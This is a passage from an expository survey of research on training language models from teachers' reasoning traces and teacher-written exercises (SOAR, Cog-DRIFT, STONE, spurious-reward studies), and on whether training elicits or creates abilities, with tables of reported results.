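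Swapped traces keep their usual structure but have no connection to the problem, so they test whether structure alone is enough. It was enough in the mazes, but in the word problems swapped traces were no better than no trace, and the longer problems needed relevant content.

The scrambled traces help show what that content has to be. Puduppully and colleagues shuffled together all the tokens from the first sentences of each trace and left the later sentences intact. In the manatee problem, the scrambled block would still contain the numbers 18 and 21, but no person could follow it. Students trained on these traces learned to write scrambled blocks themselves, and with 21% of the tokens scrambled, they did as well as students trained on correct traces. They could presumably still use the intermediate results without the grammar and order. As the scrambled part grew, students had to do more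 of the calculation without a usable earlier result, and their accuracy on long problems fell.

This is largely consistent with the theorems, because Wies and colleagues prove that correct small steps are enough for learning, not that every student needs them. A network can learn short problems from answers alone, and it can tolerate some wrong steps if the errors vary from trace to trace. But on the 15-operation problems, which are too long to calculate in one pass, students without relevant steps did little better than always answering zero. The maze results are harder to explain, because the theorems don't cover students that benefit from irrelevant text.

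Results from students trained from scratch don't establish what happens in pretrained ones. A new network has no style of its own, so it can't be used to test whether familiar text is easier to learn. It also has only its training data to learn from, whereas Gemma and OLMo had already been trained on a great deal of mathematics. They could draw on that training when a trace was wrong, or learn little more from the trace than how to set out an answer. The GSM8K results therefore don't show that traces with wrong answers can teach a student a new procedure. Valmeekam and colleagues also trained a pretrained model, Qwen3-8B, on the mazes. They report largely consistent results but warn that these are hard to interpret because the model's pretraining data are unknown.

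### Right answers with invalid traces

A student trained only on correct traces can still write invalid ones. Puduppully and colleagues used a program to check each step of a student's traces for the right quantities and correct arithmetic. On problems with 15 operations, only 0.5% of the right answers came with an invalid trace. The share rose to 7.5% at 20 operations and 31.6% at 23, well beyond anything in training.

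At 23 operations, the program could not parse 352 of the 750 such traces. In another 377, a step used the wrong quantity, but the mistake left the value unchanged in 234 of these, and a later multiplication by zero removed its effect in 119. Such coincidences are common with only 23 possible values, so the share of right answers with invalid traces might be lower in ordinary arithmetic. Validity was still a strong sign of a right answer. At 23 operations, 94% of the valid traces ended in a right answer, compared with 32% of the invalid traces.

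The maze students showed a similar decline when test mazes needed longer searches than any in training. Accuracy fell from 67.8% to 16.2%, and the share of correct paths with a valid log fell from 87.9% to 51.8%.

Misra and colleagues report that reinforcement learning from checked answers repairs bad reasoning. After training students on solutions with planted errors, they trained them with GRPO on the original GSM8K problems. Students that had started with correct solutions reached 60.7%. Students that had started with corrupt solutions came within half a point of this on average, whatever the share of errors, and the worst fell 1.8 points short. A student trained with GRPO alone reached only 35.0%.

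The first stage probably taught the student the answer format. When that stage used only eight invented sums with wrong totals, such as 655 + 115 = 26, the later score was 69.3%, higher than with the full set of correct solutions. The test accepted an answer only if it followed a particular marker, and even the wrong sums showed the student where to put the answer. With 32 attempts per problem, the student that had skipped the first stage reached 80.1%, within ten points of the others.

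Misra and colleagues checked only the answers after reinforcement learning, so their students may still have been reaching right answers through false steps. In the mazes, a program could check every log. For students trained on correct logs of mazes with randomly placed walls, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1% but lowered the share of correct paths with a valid log from 81.1% to 43.4%. On loop-free mazes, that share stayed at about 98%. Students trained on other mazes' logs also improved, to 98.5% and 99.5% on the two types, but none of their correct paths had a valid log.

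## Teachers who set easier problems instead of explaining

A teacher that has no solution to a hard problem can still help if it knows which simpler skills the problem requires. Suppose a student has to differentiate $\sin(\ln(1+e^{3x^2}))$, which takes three applications of the chain rule. If the student gets each application right one time in ten, independently, it solves the whole problem about one time in a thousand. A group of 32 attempts will therefore almost always contain no success to learn from.

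A teacher that also fails this question could set the exercise "differentiate $\ln(1+x^2)$", which needs the chain rule only once. The student gets this right one time in ten, so it has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in 32 attempts. If practice on such exercises raises its success rate to 60% for each application of the rule, the student will solve the original question 22% of the time without an explanation.

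### Rewarding the teacher for the student's progress

Sundaram and colleagues turned this idea into a training method called SOAR. The teacher and the student both start as copies of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. The researchers took problems from two sets of competition problems, MATH and HARP, keeping only those that this model had failed in all 128 attempts. They used half of these for training and held out the rest for testing.

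The teacher never sees these problems. Its prompt lists seven broad topics, such as algebra and geometry, and asks for an original problem with an answer. In each round, it writes four sets of 64 question-answer pairs. A copy of the student trains on each set for 10 updates of reinforcement learning, with the teacher's answers as the key, and then attempts 64 of the hard training problems. The teacher's reward for set $k$ is the student's gain on them:

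$$R_k=\mathrm{Acc}(S_k,Q)-\mathrm{Acc}(S,Q)$$

Here $Q$ is the sample of hard problems, $S$ is the student before the 10 updates, and $S_k$ is the student after training on set $k$. If the student solved one of the 64 problems before and two afterwards, the reward is 1/64, or about 0.016. Such small gains are noisy, so the researchers train four students on each set and average their results. Every pair in a set gets the same reward, and training makes the teacher more likely to write pairs like those in the sets that earned higher rewards.

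The student normally returns to its starting point after each round. But if the average reward over the last three rounds exceeds 0.01, about two thirds of a problem out of 64, a student trained on the best set becomes the new starting point. Sundaram and colleagues call this a promotion. Each promotion makes the teacher's task harder, because exercises that helped the old student may not help the new one. Runs lasted up to 200 rounds and had at most four promotions. The sets that led to promotions contain 128 to 256 exercises in total.

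### How much the exercises helped

The researchers trained fresh students on the exercises and the hard training problems, to test the exercises separately from the student that had trained along the way. The table shows single-attempt accuracy on the hard test problems and the chance that at least one of 32 attempts is right. Untrained students score above zero because a model that fails a problem 128 times may still solve it on another attempt.

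| What the student trained on | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 32 attempts | HARP, 1 attempt | HARP, 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3% | 7.5% | 0.2% | 6.4% |
| Hard problems only | 0.5% | 9.6% | 0.4% | 8.2% |
| Hard problems and SOAR's exercises | 1.7% | 18.9% | 0.7% | 12.3% |
| Hard problems and 128 ordinary MATH problems | 2.1% | 21.8% | 0.6% | 11.9% |
| Hard problems and 6,750 ordinary MATH problems | 2.7% | 22.0% | 1.7% | 16.2% |

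Sundaram and colleagues describe the single-attempt gains over training on hard problems alone as fourfold on MATH and twofold on HARP, though the rounded scores give ratios of 3.4 and 1.75. The student solved about six of the 360 MATH test problems instead of two, and about five of the 714 HARP problems instead of three. The gains with 32 attempts are easier to distinguish from chance.

More computation could explain part of the improvement. When the researchers trained the student on only the hard MATH problems, but with 128 attempts per problem instead of 32, it reached 1.4% with one attempt and 12.4% with 32. Results varied so much between runs that the gap between 1.4% and 1.7% means little. SOAR used far more computation than either comparison. Each run took 32 GPUs for 48 to 60 hours, while training a fresh student took eight GPUs for about 12 hours.

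The exercises also helped on hard problems from OlympiadBench, which was not used to train the teacher. With 32 attempts, students scored 10.6% with the exercises developed for MATH and 12.0% with those developed for HARP, compared with 6.9% without exercises. Training made the teacher better at setting exercises, but it was still no better than the original model at solving the hard MATH problems.

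### Rewarding difficulty instead of progress

Measuring a student's progress is expensive, and many earlier methods reward the teacher for something easier to measure. Sundaram and colleagues tested one such reward. If the student's answers match the teacher's in a share $s$ of attempts at a question, the reward is

$$r=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } s=0\\ 1-s & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

This approach favors questions that the student can answer, but not easily. It doesn't need true answers to the hard problems, but it also doesn't account for whether the exercises help the student solve those problems.

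Students of these teachers averaged 14.1% on MATH and 9.6% on HARP with 32 attempts, better than students trained on hard problems alone but worse than those trained with SOAR. Results differed widely between the three teachers, and one produced exercises that led to little or no progress on any benchmark. All three teachers' rewards had risen smoothly during training, so this failure was not visible in the reward.

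The likely cause is a loss of variety. The researchers measured the effective number of distinct ideas in a set of 128 exercises. The untrained model's exercises scored 34.9, those from teachers rewarded for progress scored 32.0 to 34.7, and those from teachers rewarded for difficulty scored only 10.8. Once a teacher finds one kind of suitably difficult question, it can keep earning the difficulty reward by repeating it.

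### Exercises with wrong answers

Some of SOAR's exercises are ordinary textbook problems, such as finding the area of a path one meter wide around a garden of 15 by 8 meters, correctly answered as 50. Another exercise gives 2 as "the value of x" for $f(x)=(x^2+1)/(x-1)$, although there is no equation to solve. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged 64.6% of the exercises to be well-posed and only 32.8% to have correct answers. Exercises from teachers rewarded for difficulty were less useful, though 55.5% had correct answers.

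A wrong answer in the key often has no effect on the student's reasoning. If the key for the garden path gave 60, a student that never wrote 60 would fail every attempt and learn nothing from the problem. A wrong key does harm when the student reaches the same wrong answer, because training then reinforces the mistake. This could easily happen in SOAR because the teacher and student start as the same model. The teacher's reward provides some protection, since it is lower for sets that make the student worse at real problems.

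The evidence supports the claim that exercises can help even when many of their answers are wrong. Sundaram and colleagues go further and conclude that a question's structure matters more than the correctness of its answer. However, they did not correct the answers and train on the same questions again, so how much the errors mattered is unknown. On MATH, ordinary problems with human-checked answers did slightly better than SOAR's exercises. On HARP, training on SOAR's exercises gave a score of 12.3% with 32 attempts, compared with 8.7% for training on 128 real HARP problems, so correct answers are not enough if the problems are unsuitable.

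SOAR still depends on correct answers to the hard problems. The answers never appear in the teacher's prompt, but they determine its reward. Someone must already have solved those problems or be able to check answers to them.

### Building the answer into the question

*Cog-DRIFT* (Chen, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) uses the true answers more directly. One of its problems asks for the largest number of cells in a 9 × 9 board that can be cut along both diagonals without the board falling apart. An easier version offers four choices (18, 24, 15 and the correct answer, 21), another offers ten, and a third shows some of the answer's digits. The student has to write the number, not the letter of a choice. Each problem starts in the four-choice version and moves to the next version when at least half of the student's attempts succeed, until it reaches the original question.

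Unlike a chain-rule exercise, these versions narrow the search without teaching a separate skill. They also make it easier to guess the right answer. On problems that Qwen3-4B had failed in all 64 attempts, it got 33.8% of the four-choice versions right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Many rewards early in training must therefore go to guesses.

The method nevertheless worked better than training on the original questions. On hard problems that the models had not solved before training, Qwen3-4B reached 10.1% and Llama-3.2-3B reached 8.6%. Ordinary GRPO brought Qwen to 6.4% and left Llama at zero. The average over six benchmarks, five of them unrelated to the training problems, rose from 35.9% to 40.9% for Qwen and from 13.2% to 17.7% for Llama, while GRPO lowered both averages.

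Training on several versions seems to have mattered. In a simpler experiment without the gradual progression, Qwen scored 15.7% on a set of olympiad problems before training. It scored 14.8% after training on four-choice versions, 16.2% after training on versions with missing digits, and 18.4% after training on both.

Some of the 8,922 problems that Qwen never solved referred to missing figures, left out conditions or had wrong answers in the key. Chen, Prasad and colleagues kept only the 958 for which GPT-5.4, a stronger model from OpenAI, usually reached the listed answer. Llama's accuracy on MATH was 32.2% after training on this selection and 24.2% after training on the full collection, though Qwen's hardly changed. The selection helps remove flawed problems, but it also limits training to problems that a stronger model could solve.

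### Choosing easier problems without an answer key

A teacher that sees the hard problem can write easier versions of it, but some of these reduce performance on the hard problem. In *Asking the Right Questions*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2026) had models write an easier problem, solve it, and then attempt the hard one with the easier problem and its solution in the prompt. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, improved from 69.8% to 72.8% on a set of 100 competition problems. The average gain was small because it included both helpful and harmful easier problems. The best ones improved success rates much more, but the researchers identified them by checking answers to the hard problem against the key.

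Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Simplify, Agree, Distill*, tried to choose useful problems without an answer key. Their method, STONE, relies on how often a model's attempts at a problem give the same answer. They first had Qwen3-4B attempt 29,434 mathematics problems eight times each, and selected the 9,218 on which no more than six attempts gave the same answer. The most common answer is a poor substitute for a key on these problems. On 28% of them, every answer appeared in fewer than half of the attempts. On the rest, the most common answer was right only 69% of the time, so only about half of the selected problems had a correct majority answer.

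The model then writes three easier problems for each selected problem and attempts each easier one eight times. STONE keeps an easier problem if at least six attempts give the same answer, if the attempts agree more than those on the hard problem do, and if that answer differs from the most common answer to the hard problem. The last rule removes problems that merely reword the original. In one example, the hard problem asks for the sum of the fifth powers of three cosines, and the easier ones ask for their sum and for the sum of their squares.

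A simple model shows why agreement might be more trustworthy on easier problems. Suppose a problem has $k$ steps, and the model gets each one right with probability $p>\tfrac12$. If attempts agree only when they agree at every step, then

$$\Pr(\text{two attempts agree})\le p^k$$

If a task has ten steps and the model gets each one right with probability $p=0.8$, two attempts at the whole task agree at most 11% of the time. On a single step, at least six of eight attempts are right 80% of the time, and six or more agree on a wrong answer about 0.1% of the time. These figures assume that mistakes are independent, so they don't apply to a mistake that the model makes every time.

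Claude Opus 5, a much stronger model, later judged the easier problems that Qwen3-4B had written in thinking mode. It rated 78% of the problems STONE kept as well-posed and correctly answered, compared with 27% of those STONE rejected. Among kept problems, the share was about the same (81%) when the most common answer to the hard problem was wrong. No person checked these judgments, but Claude correctly answered 93.5% of the hard problems that had a numerical answer key.

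For training, STONE adds up to two easier problems to the teacher's prompt, along with their worked solutions but not the final answers. Self-distillation then proceeds as it does with a reference solution, and the student never sees the easier problems. The table shows average accuracy on five sets of competition problems after training on the selected problems, with the procedure otherwise unchanged.

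| What the teacher saw | 4B, thinking off | 8B, thinking off | 4B, thinking on | 8B, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 41.0% | 43.6% | 74.9% | 76.1% |
| The true solution | 44.9% | 53.3% | 77.9% | 78.7% |
| The model's own majority solution | 45.2% | 58.0% | 77.4% | 78.9% |
| Easier problems with solutions | 54.2% | 66.3% | 77.6% | 79.2% |

With thinking off, students gained much more from the easier problems than from the true solution, but the three methods were about equal with thinking on. On Google's Gemma 4 E4B, STONE also roughly matched training with true solutions in both modes. Chen, Xiao and colleagues report the best checkpoint for each benchmark, and picking it requires the test answers, so their scores are somewhat optimistic for every method.

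The easier problems did not work by helping the teacher find a solution. With thinking off, Qwen3-4B solved 46% of a sample of the hard problems by itself, 47% with the easier problems in its prompt, and 91% with the true solution. Like Tian and colleagues, the researchers suspect that a full solution limits the teacher to one approach, and they suggest that worked examples help it judge the student's steps. The student may also be learning a general way of working. With thinking off, 71% of the 4B student's competition answers contained "Wait" after STONE, compared with 35% before training and 30% after training with true solutions. But answers with such words were no more accurate than other answers to the same problem. Testing a teacher that sees worked solutions to unrelated problems would show whether the problems have to be stepping stones.

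### When consistency misleads

STONE is vulnerable to consistent mistakes both when it chooses hard problems and when it filters the easier ones. Chen, Xiao and colleagues' percentages for all 29,434 problems imply that Qwen3-4B gave consistent but wrong answers to roughly 1,400 of them. STONE does not count these as hard, so it writes no easier problems for them, although the model could learn from each one.

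Agreement among a model's answers can also be nearly useless as a filter when the questions are too hard. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026), two small models answered each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions 64 times. On the questions where its answers agreed most, Qwen2.5-7B's most common answer was right 52.5% of the time. Llama-3-8B's was right only 28.6% of the time, which is close to guessing and lower than on the questions where its answers agreed least. Bahuguna also tested a rule that accepted an answer if at least six of eight attempts agreed, the same threshold as in STONE, and otherwise took the most common of 64 answers. This was no more accurate than taking the most common of 64 answers for every question. STONE's threshold therefore seems to work because its problems are easy enough for the model, and it would not protect a model that misjudges which problems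 are easy for it.

Training on majority answers can make a shared mistake worse. Suppose 40% of a student's attempts give one wrong answer, 30% give the right one, and the rest are scattered. Rewarding attempts that match the majority makes the wrong answer more common in the next round. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this loop and reports that the share of majority answers that are wrong rises sharply with difficulty. STONE partly avoids the loop because it selects the easier problems once, before training, and keeps the teacher fixed.

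Wrong majority answers do not always do much damage, however. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson (2026) found that a problem's own update accounts for less than 1% of the change in the student's output on that problem, because all problems in a batch change the same parameters. If the errors are unrelated, their effects largely cancel out across a large batch, even when many answers are wrong. On five models, errors in the majority answers were no more related than random rewards would be, and the resulting updates closely matched those from true answers. This may help explain why SOAR's students learned from exercises with so many wrong answers, though Wilson did not test SOAR.

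Errors with a common cause would not cancel out. If a model never converts feet to inches, its easy problems about cutting wire could all pass STONE's agreement test and teach the same mistake.

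## Whether the student gains a new ability or uses one it had

In Sundaram and colleagues' study, the student got better at hard problems by practising on exercises from a teacher that could not solve those problems. The exercises may have taught the student something new (acquisition) or helped it use mathematics it had already learned in pretraining (elicitation).

If training only elicits an ability the student already has, the teacher may not need to know much, but the student's prior ability limits what any teacher can achieve. If the student gains a new ability, the information has to come from a source such as the teacher's explanations, an answer key or the student's own trial and error.

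### What failed attempts prove

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines a model's capability boundary as the set of problems it would solve at least once with unlimited attempts. Training expands the boundary if it adds a problem to this set. Taken literally, this definition is hard to use. A language model normally gives every token some probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write a correct solution to any problem, as would a program that picks tokens at random.

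A usable definition needs a limit on the number of attempts. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) asks whether correct solutions are common enough to find within a feasible number of attempts. Under such a limit, training elicits an ability if the student becomes more reliable on problems it could already solve, and the student acquires an ability if it starts to solve problems it previously couldn't. A higher score alone could result from either. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that the choice between imitation and reinforcement learning doesn't determine which one occurred either.

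The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

Researchers don't know $p$, so they make $n$ attempts, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, count the $c$ correct ones and calculate

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k}=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of $k$ attempts that contain no success. If three of eight attempts at the tennis-ball problem are correct, the estimate of pass@2 is 1 − 10/28, or about 64%.

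If all $n$ attempts fail, the estimate is zero for every $k$, but the true success rate may not be. The highest rate that is compatible with $n$ failures at 95% confidence is

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After 128 failures, the upper limit on the student's success rate is about 2.3%, and after 64 it is about 4.6%. A student with a success rate of 2.3% would still succeed at least once in about 17% of groups of eight attempts, so ordinary reinforcement learning would sometimes have a success to learn from. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 failures. These limits apply to a single problem. Researchers who sort thousands of problems and keep those with no successes will also keep some that the student can solve but failed by chance.

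A student can also get a problem right by guessing. Answers in the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a student guessing at random would get a given problem right at least once in 256 attempts about 23% of the time.

### Untrained models catch up when they get more attempts

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares models before and after reinforcement learning from checked answers, using pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the untrained ones overtook them as the number of attempts grew. With 128 attempts per problem, an untrained 32B model solved about 9% more of the Minerva problems than its trained version. In another run, training raised single-attempt accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share solved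 at least once in 256 attempts fell.

An invented example with two problems shows how this can happen. Before training, a student solves the first problem 30% of the time and the second 2% of the time. Training raises the first rate to 90% and lowers the second to zero, so average accuracy on one attempt rises from 16% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each problem, however, the untrained student almost certainly solves both, while the trained student solves only the first.

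To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the responses that reached the correct answer on the hardest GSM8K problems each model had solved. The untrained model had at least one sound solution for 24 out of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 out of 25. On the hardest AIME problems, the untrained model had one for five out of six and the trained model for four out of six, so lucky guesses explained a larger share of the solved problems there. They found the same pattern in programming, where guessing a program that passes every test is nearly impossible.

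The pattern appeared in three sizes of Qwen2.5 and in Llama 3.1 8B, so it isn't limited to one model family, but it doesn't always hold. Qu cites experiments in which Bansal and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to unfinished pretraining checkpoints and improved accuracy at large $k$ as well as on single attempts. When they trained on worked examples first, reinforcement learning mostly made the model more reliable at what it could already do.

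By contrast, a 7B student trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces did better than it had before that training at every number of attempts that Yue and colleagues tested. They interpret this as the student learning new reasoning patterns from a stronger teacher. However, they compared models that others had already released, so the training text differed in amount and length as well as source. Some of the advantage could come from practice at writing long solutions.

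### Gains from random rewards and tiny training sets

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found more surprising evidence for elicitation in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO using random rewards. Accuracy on 500 problems from MATH rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards depended on the right answers. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so they cannot have taught the model any mathematics.

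Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to GRPO's limit on how far an update can usefully raise a token's probability, typically 1.2 times its old value. A token with a probability of 0.01 reaches this limit at 0.012, but a token with a probability of 0.9 never reaches it, because 1.2 × 0.9 is more than 1. Random rewards push tokens up as often as down, but the limit blocks more of the upward pushes on rare tokens, so training strengthens the model's existing tendencies. Qwen2.5-Math already tended to reason by writing code without running it, which it did in 65% of its answers before training and in over 90% afterwards.

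The effect often failed to appear in Llama 3 and OLMo 2, and *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of the debate, adds that even Qwen's gains largely vanished on the 2025 AIME. One explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test problems in training. Given the first 60% of each problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the 500 MATH problems, while Llama 3.1 8B could do so for 3.8%. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) builds on this explanation and hypothesizes that random rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the contamination explanation because the training data in its experiments don't appear among the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math.

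Part of the gain may also come from underestimating the model's score before training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardized scores for the same models. Most of the papers reported a score before training that was well below the standardized one, and in quite a few, the trained model scored lower than the untrained model's standardized score. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that Qwen's official chat format alone greatly lowered the untrained model's accuracy. Training that teaches a model to handle an awkward format raises its score without improving its mathematics.

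In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) avoided the memorization problem by generating new arithmetic problems. They trained versions of OLMo-2-7B saved at different points in its pretraining, once with true rewards and once with random ones.

| Version of OLMo-2-7B | Average gain, true rewards | Average gain, random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Early in pretraining (34 billion tokens) | +0.4 points | +0.5 points |
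| End of general pretraining (3,896 billion) | +79.5 points | +4.3 points |
| After 5 billion more tokens of selected, task-focused text | not comparable | +26.8 points |

Random rewards can therefore help a model outside the Qwen family on problems it has not seen, but the effect was erratic. Four of the eight runs behind the last figure reached 59% to 77.5%, while the others gained little or nothing. Across twelve versions from that later stage, the average change ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points in only three.

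In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem and show the reasoning. Accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. The model could not have learned any arithmetic from random tokens, so the training must have made it better at using what it knew. But choosing the best run requires correct answers, so someone without an answer key could not rely on this method.

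Random rewards can therefore produce large gains in some models by bringing out abilities they already have, but true rewards may do more than that. When trained from the end of general pretraining, OLMo-2 gained far more from true rewards than from random ones. But it scored 2.5% at the start, so it already gave some right answers that true rewards could reinforce, and these figures alone don't show whether it gained a new ability.

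Gains from very small training sets also suggest that the student is using an ability it already had, since it can hardly learn much mathematics from a few examples. Chandak and colleagues quote a gain of 24.4 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B from reinforcement learning on a single example, but this figure comes from the same comparison with a doubtful starting score. Misra and colleagues' eight sums with wrong totals are clearer evidence, because they improved later training even though the only correct thing they taught was where to put the answer. But small sets of traces don't always produce large gains. Qwen3-1.7B improved by only 3.0 points on average after imitating 128 traces from a much stronger model.

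### Putting known skills together

Explanations can give a small network a new ability, and students trained from scratch are the simplest examples. Before training, the networks in He and colleagues' study could not add on a clock face, and the agents in Lampinen and colleagues' study could not pick the odd object out, so neither had an existing ability for explanations to draw out. Pretrained models are harder to judge because they usually know something relevant to any problem they are given.

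Qu calls a task composition-limited when the student knows every step of the solution but can't combine them. To identify such a task, a researcher gives the student the correct intermediate result before each step and asks it to do only that step. If the student does well on the separate steps but never completes the whole problem, learning to combine them would count as acquisition by the definition above, even though none of the steps is new.

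Qu describes an experiment by Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that trained students on weak teachers' traces. Yuan's team taught a model individual functions, such as $f$ and $g$, but withheld the combination $f(g(x))$. The model then learned the combination through reinforcement learning, and the skill carried over to new settings. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) reports related evidence from countdown. Its students learned to solve problems with more numbers than those in training, using arrangements of operations they had not seen.

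*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used biographies of invented people so that the student, Qwen2.5-1.5B, could not already know the facts. A typical question asks for the occupation of the business partner of a magazine's chief editor. The prompt says who the editor is, but the student has to recall the partner and the occupation from training. Students trained on worked examples of these combined questions answered 90% of familiar types correctly, but only 18% of questions with a relationship that had never appeared in a training question. Students that had practised recalling facts and reading them from a prompt as separate skills scored 35% on the familiar types and 24% on the unfamiliar ones. Reinforcement learning on combined questions then greatly improved the students that had practised the skills separately, on both types of question, while those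 trained on worked examples gained almost nothing.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning creates new skills if the student has mastered the parts. But the second group was already right about a quarter of the time on the hardest questions, so it could solve many of them, and there were plenty of correct answers for training to reinforce.

Reinforcement learning tends to fail when a student almost never combines the steps by chance. Qu trained three small models that could reliably do every step of a synthetic task, and found that some didn't improve because they never produced a complete solution during training. A modest number of worked examples that combined the steps fixed this. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems helped only if the student had first seen examples of chains of two. In *Compositional Self-Improvement*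 (2026), students had to apply four string operations in a row. They stayed below 3% with reinforcement learning alone, but reached about 40% to 48% with worked examples of combined operations, and 50% to 61% after reinforcement learning was added. In *OMEGA* (2025), a set of mathematics tests, students mastered each skill in a pair separately but usually failed when a problem needed both, and they scored near zero on problems that needed a new strategy.

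These results are more compatible than they seem. Reinforcement learning can teach a combination that the student occasionally finds by chance, and a few worked examples can supply one that it never finds. This is encouraging for a teacher that can't solve the hard problem, because it may be able to write a two-step worked example even when it can't complete a chain of five steps.

Barzilai and colleagues' theory shows why pass@k can miss this kind of learning. In the earlier 20-step example, the student recovers from enough of its mistakes to reach the right answer in about 12% of attempts, so by pass@k it can already solve the problem. But it gets all 20 steps right only about once in a million attempts. If reinforcement learning teaches it to get every step right every time, this would count as elicitation when judged by final answers but as acquisition when judged by the reasoning.

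### Problems that failed in all 64 attempts

Zhu and Han (2026), in *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, used a teacher's traces to start reinforcement learning on problems the student seemed unable to solve. The student, Qwen3-1.7B, had failed 147 of 2,000 competition problems in all 64 attempts. The teacher, the far larger DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote a trace in separate steps for each of the 147 and solved 136. The researchers kept the 128 with the shortest text. They put the first part of the trace in the student's prompt as a hint and had the student write a complete solution. The table shows how often at least one of eight attempts succeeded on the 147 problems before any training.

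| Share of the teacher's trace in the prompt | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved within eight attempts | 2.2% | 34.0% | 53.6% | 72.3% | 85.4% |

When the student saw a quarter of the trace, at least one attempt succeeded on many problems where all had failed before, so GRPO had something to learn from. To withdraw the hints, Zhu and Han kept a maximum hint length for each problem, starting with the whole trace. Each time the problem came up, they picked a random length between zero and the maximum. If at least half of the eight attempts succeeded, that length became the new maximum. The maximum never rose after failures. By the end of training, the student worked without a hint about 60% of the time.

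The next table compares this method with ordinary GRPO on all 2,000 problems and with imitation of the 128 traces. No student saw a hint when tested. The second column covers 22 problems not used in training, which the untrained student had also failed 64 times.

| Training | Nine tests, one attempt | 22 hard problems, one attempt | 90 AIME problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | 0.6% | 57.8% |
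| Imitating the traces | 39.8% | 13.6% | – |
| Ordinary GRPO | 44.3% | 23.9% | 60.0% |
| GRPO with fading hints | 47.3% | 31.8% | 70.0% |

The last column is the best evidence here that the student gained a new ability. With 256 attempts per problem, the student trained with hints solved about 63 of the 90 AIME problems, compared with 52 for the untrained student. If training had only made the student more reliable on problems it could already solve, the gap should have been close to zero. A 0.6B student also scored ten points higher when trained with hints than with ordinary GRPO. Imitating the same traces helped much less on single attempts, so the student seems to have benefited from working out its own solutions after a partial explanation.

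However, some of the 147 problems were already within the student's reach. Without hints, it solved 2.2% of them in eight more attempts, and ordinary GRPO raised this to about 24% without the teacher's help. The student was also limited to 8,192 tokens per attempt, so it may have failed some problems because it ran out of space. Learning to write shorter solutions would then look like a new ability. Both students came from the Qwen3 family.

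The teacher was also much stronger than the student and could solve nearly all of the problems. The experiment supports the view that a capable teacher's explanations can take a student beyond what it could do before. It doesn't show that explanations from a teacher that fails the same problems could do this.

### What a decisive experiment would need

Researchers could test whether the student gains a new ability or uses one it had by inventing units with their own conversion rules and giving it problems that need several conversions. These units would not appear in any model's pretraining data, and a program could check every step. The researchers would first teach the student each conversion separately, then give it 3,000 attempts at each combined problem. If the student never solved a problem, its true success rate on that problem would be at most about 0.1%, at 95% confidence.

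One group of students would train on the teacher's traces of combined problems, and a second group would train on traces the student wrote itself. If the second group improved as much, the teacher's reasoning would have added little. The student has no correct traces for problems it never solves, but it could write some if given the answer, as in STaR, or use its traces from easier problems. Both groups would need to train on the same number of tokens, since longer traces give more practice at writing long solutions. A third group trained with random rewards would show how much any training improves the score, and putting a few worked examples in the untrained student's prompt would show how much of the improvement comes from learning the format.

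The researchers would report results at one attempt and at 256 or more, and count a problem as solved only if the reasoning was valid. They would also repeat the experiment with at least one model from outside the Qwen family, because the results with random rewards differed so much between model families.

Zhu and Han's experiment meets some of these conditions, including the large number of attempts and the comparison with imitation. The most useful way to extend it would be to replace DeepSeek-V3.2 with a weak teacher, or with a copy of the student that has seen only the final answer. That would show how much of the gain depends on a teacher that can solve the problems.

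## Tasks where nobody can check the answer or the explanation

Suppose an overseer has to train a model to write 200-page proofs and analyses of how a proposed tax would affect employment. The overseer can't write these or tell whether one is right, and no expert has worked through the problems.

Many of the methods described so far depend on correct answers and would not work on these tasks. Reinforcement learning from checked answers would have nothing to check against. STaR could not show the model the correct answer as a hint or use it to filter the model's reasoning. An informed teacher would have no solution to look at. If the overseer supplied a guess, Cetin and colleagues' reward would favor a good explanation of the guess, whether the guess was true or false. Sundaram and colleagues' teacher could still write exercises, but nobody could tell which ones made the student better at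 the hard problems.

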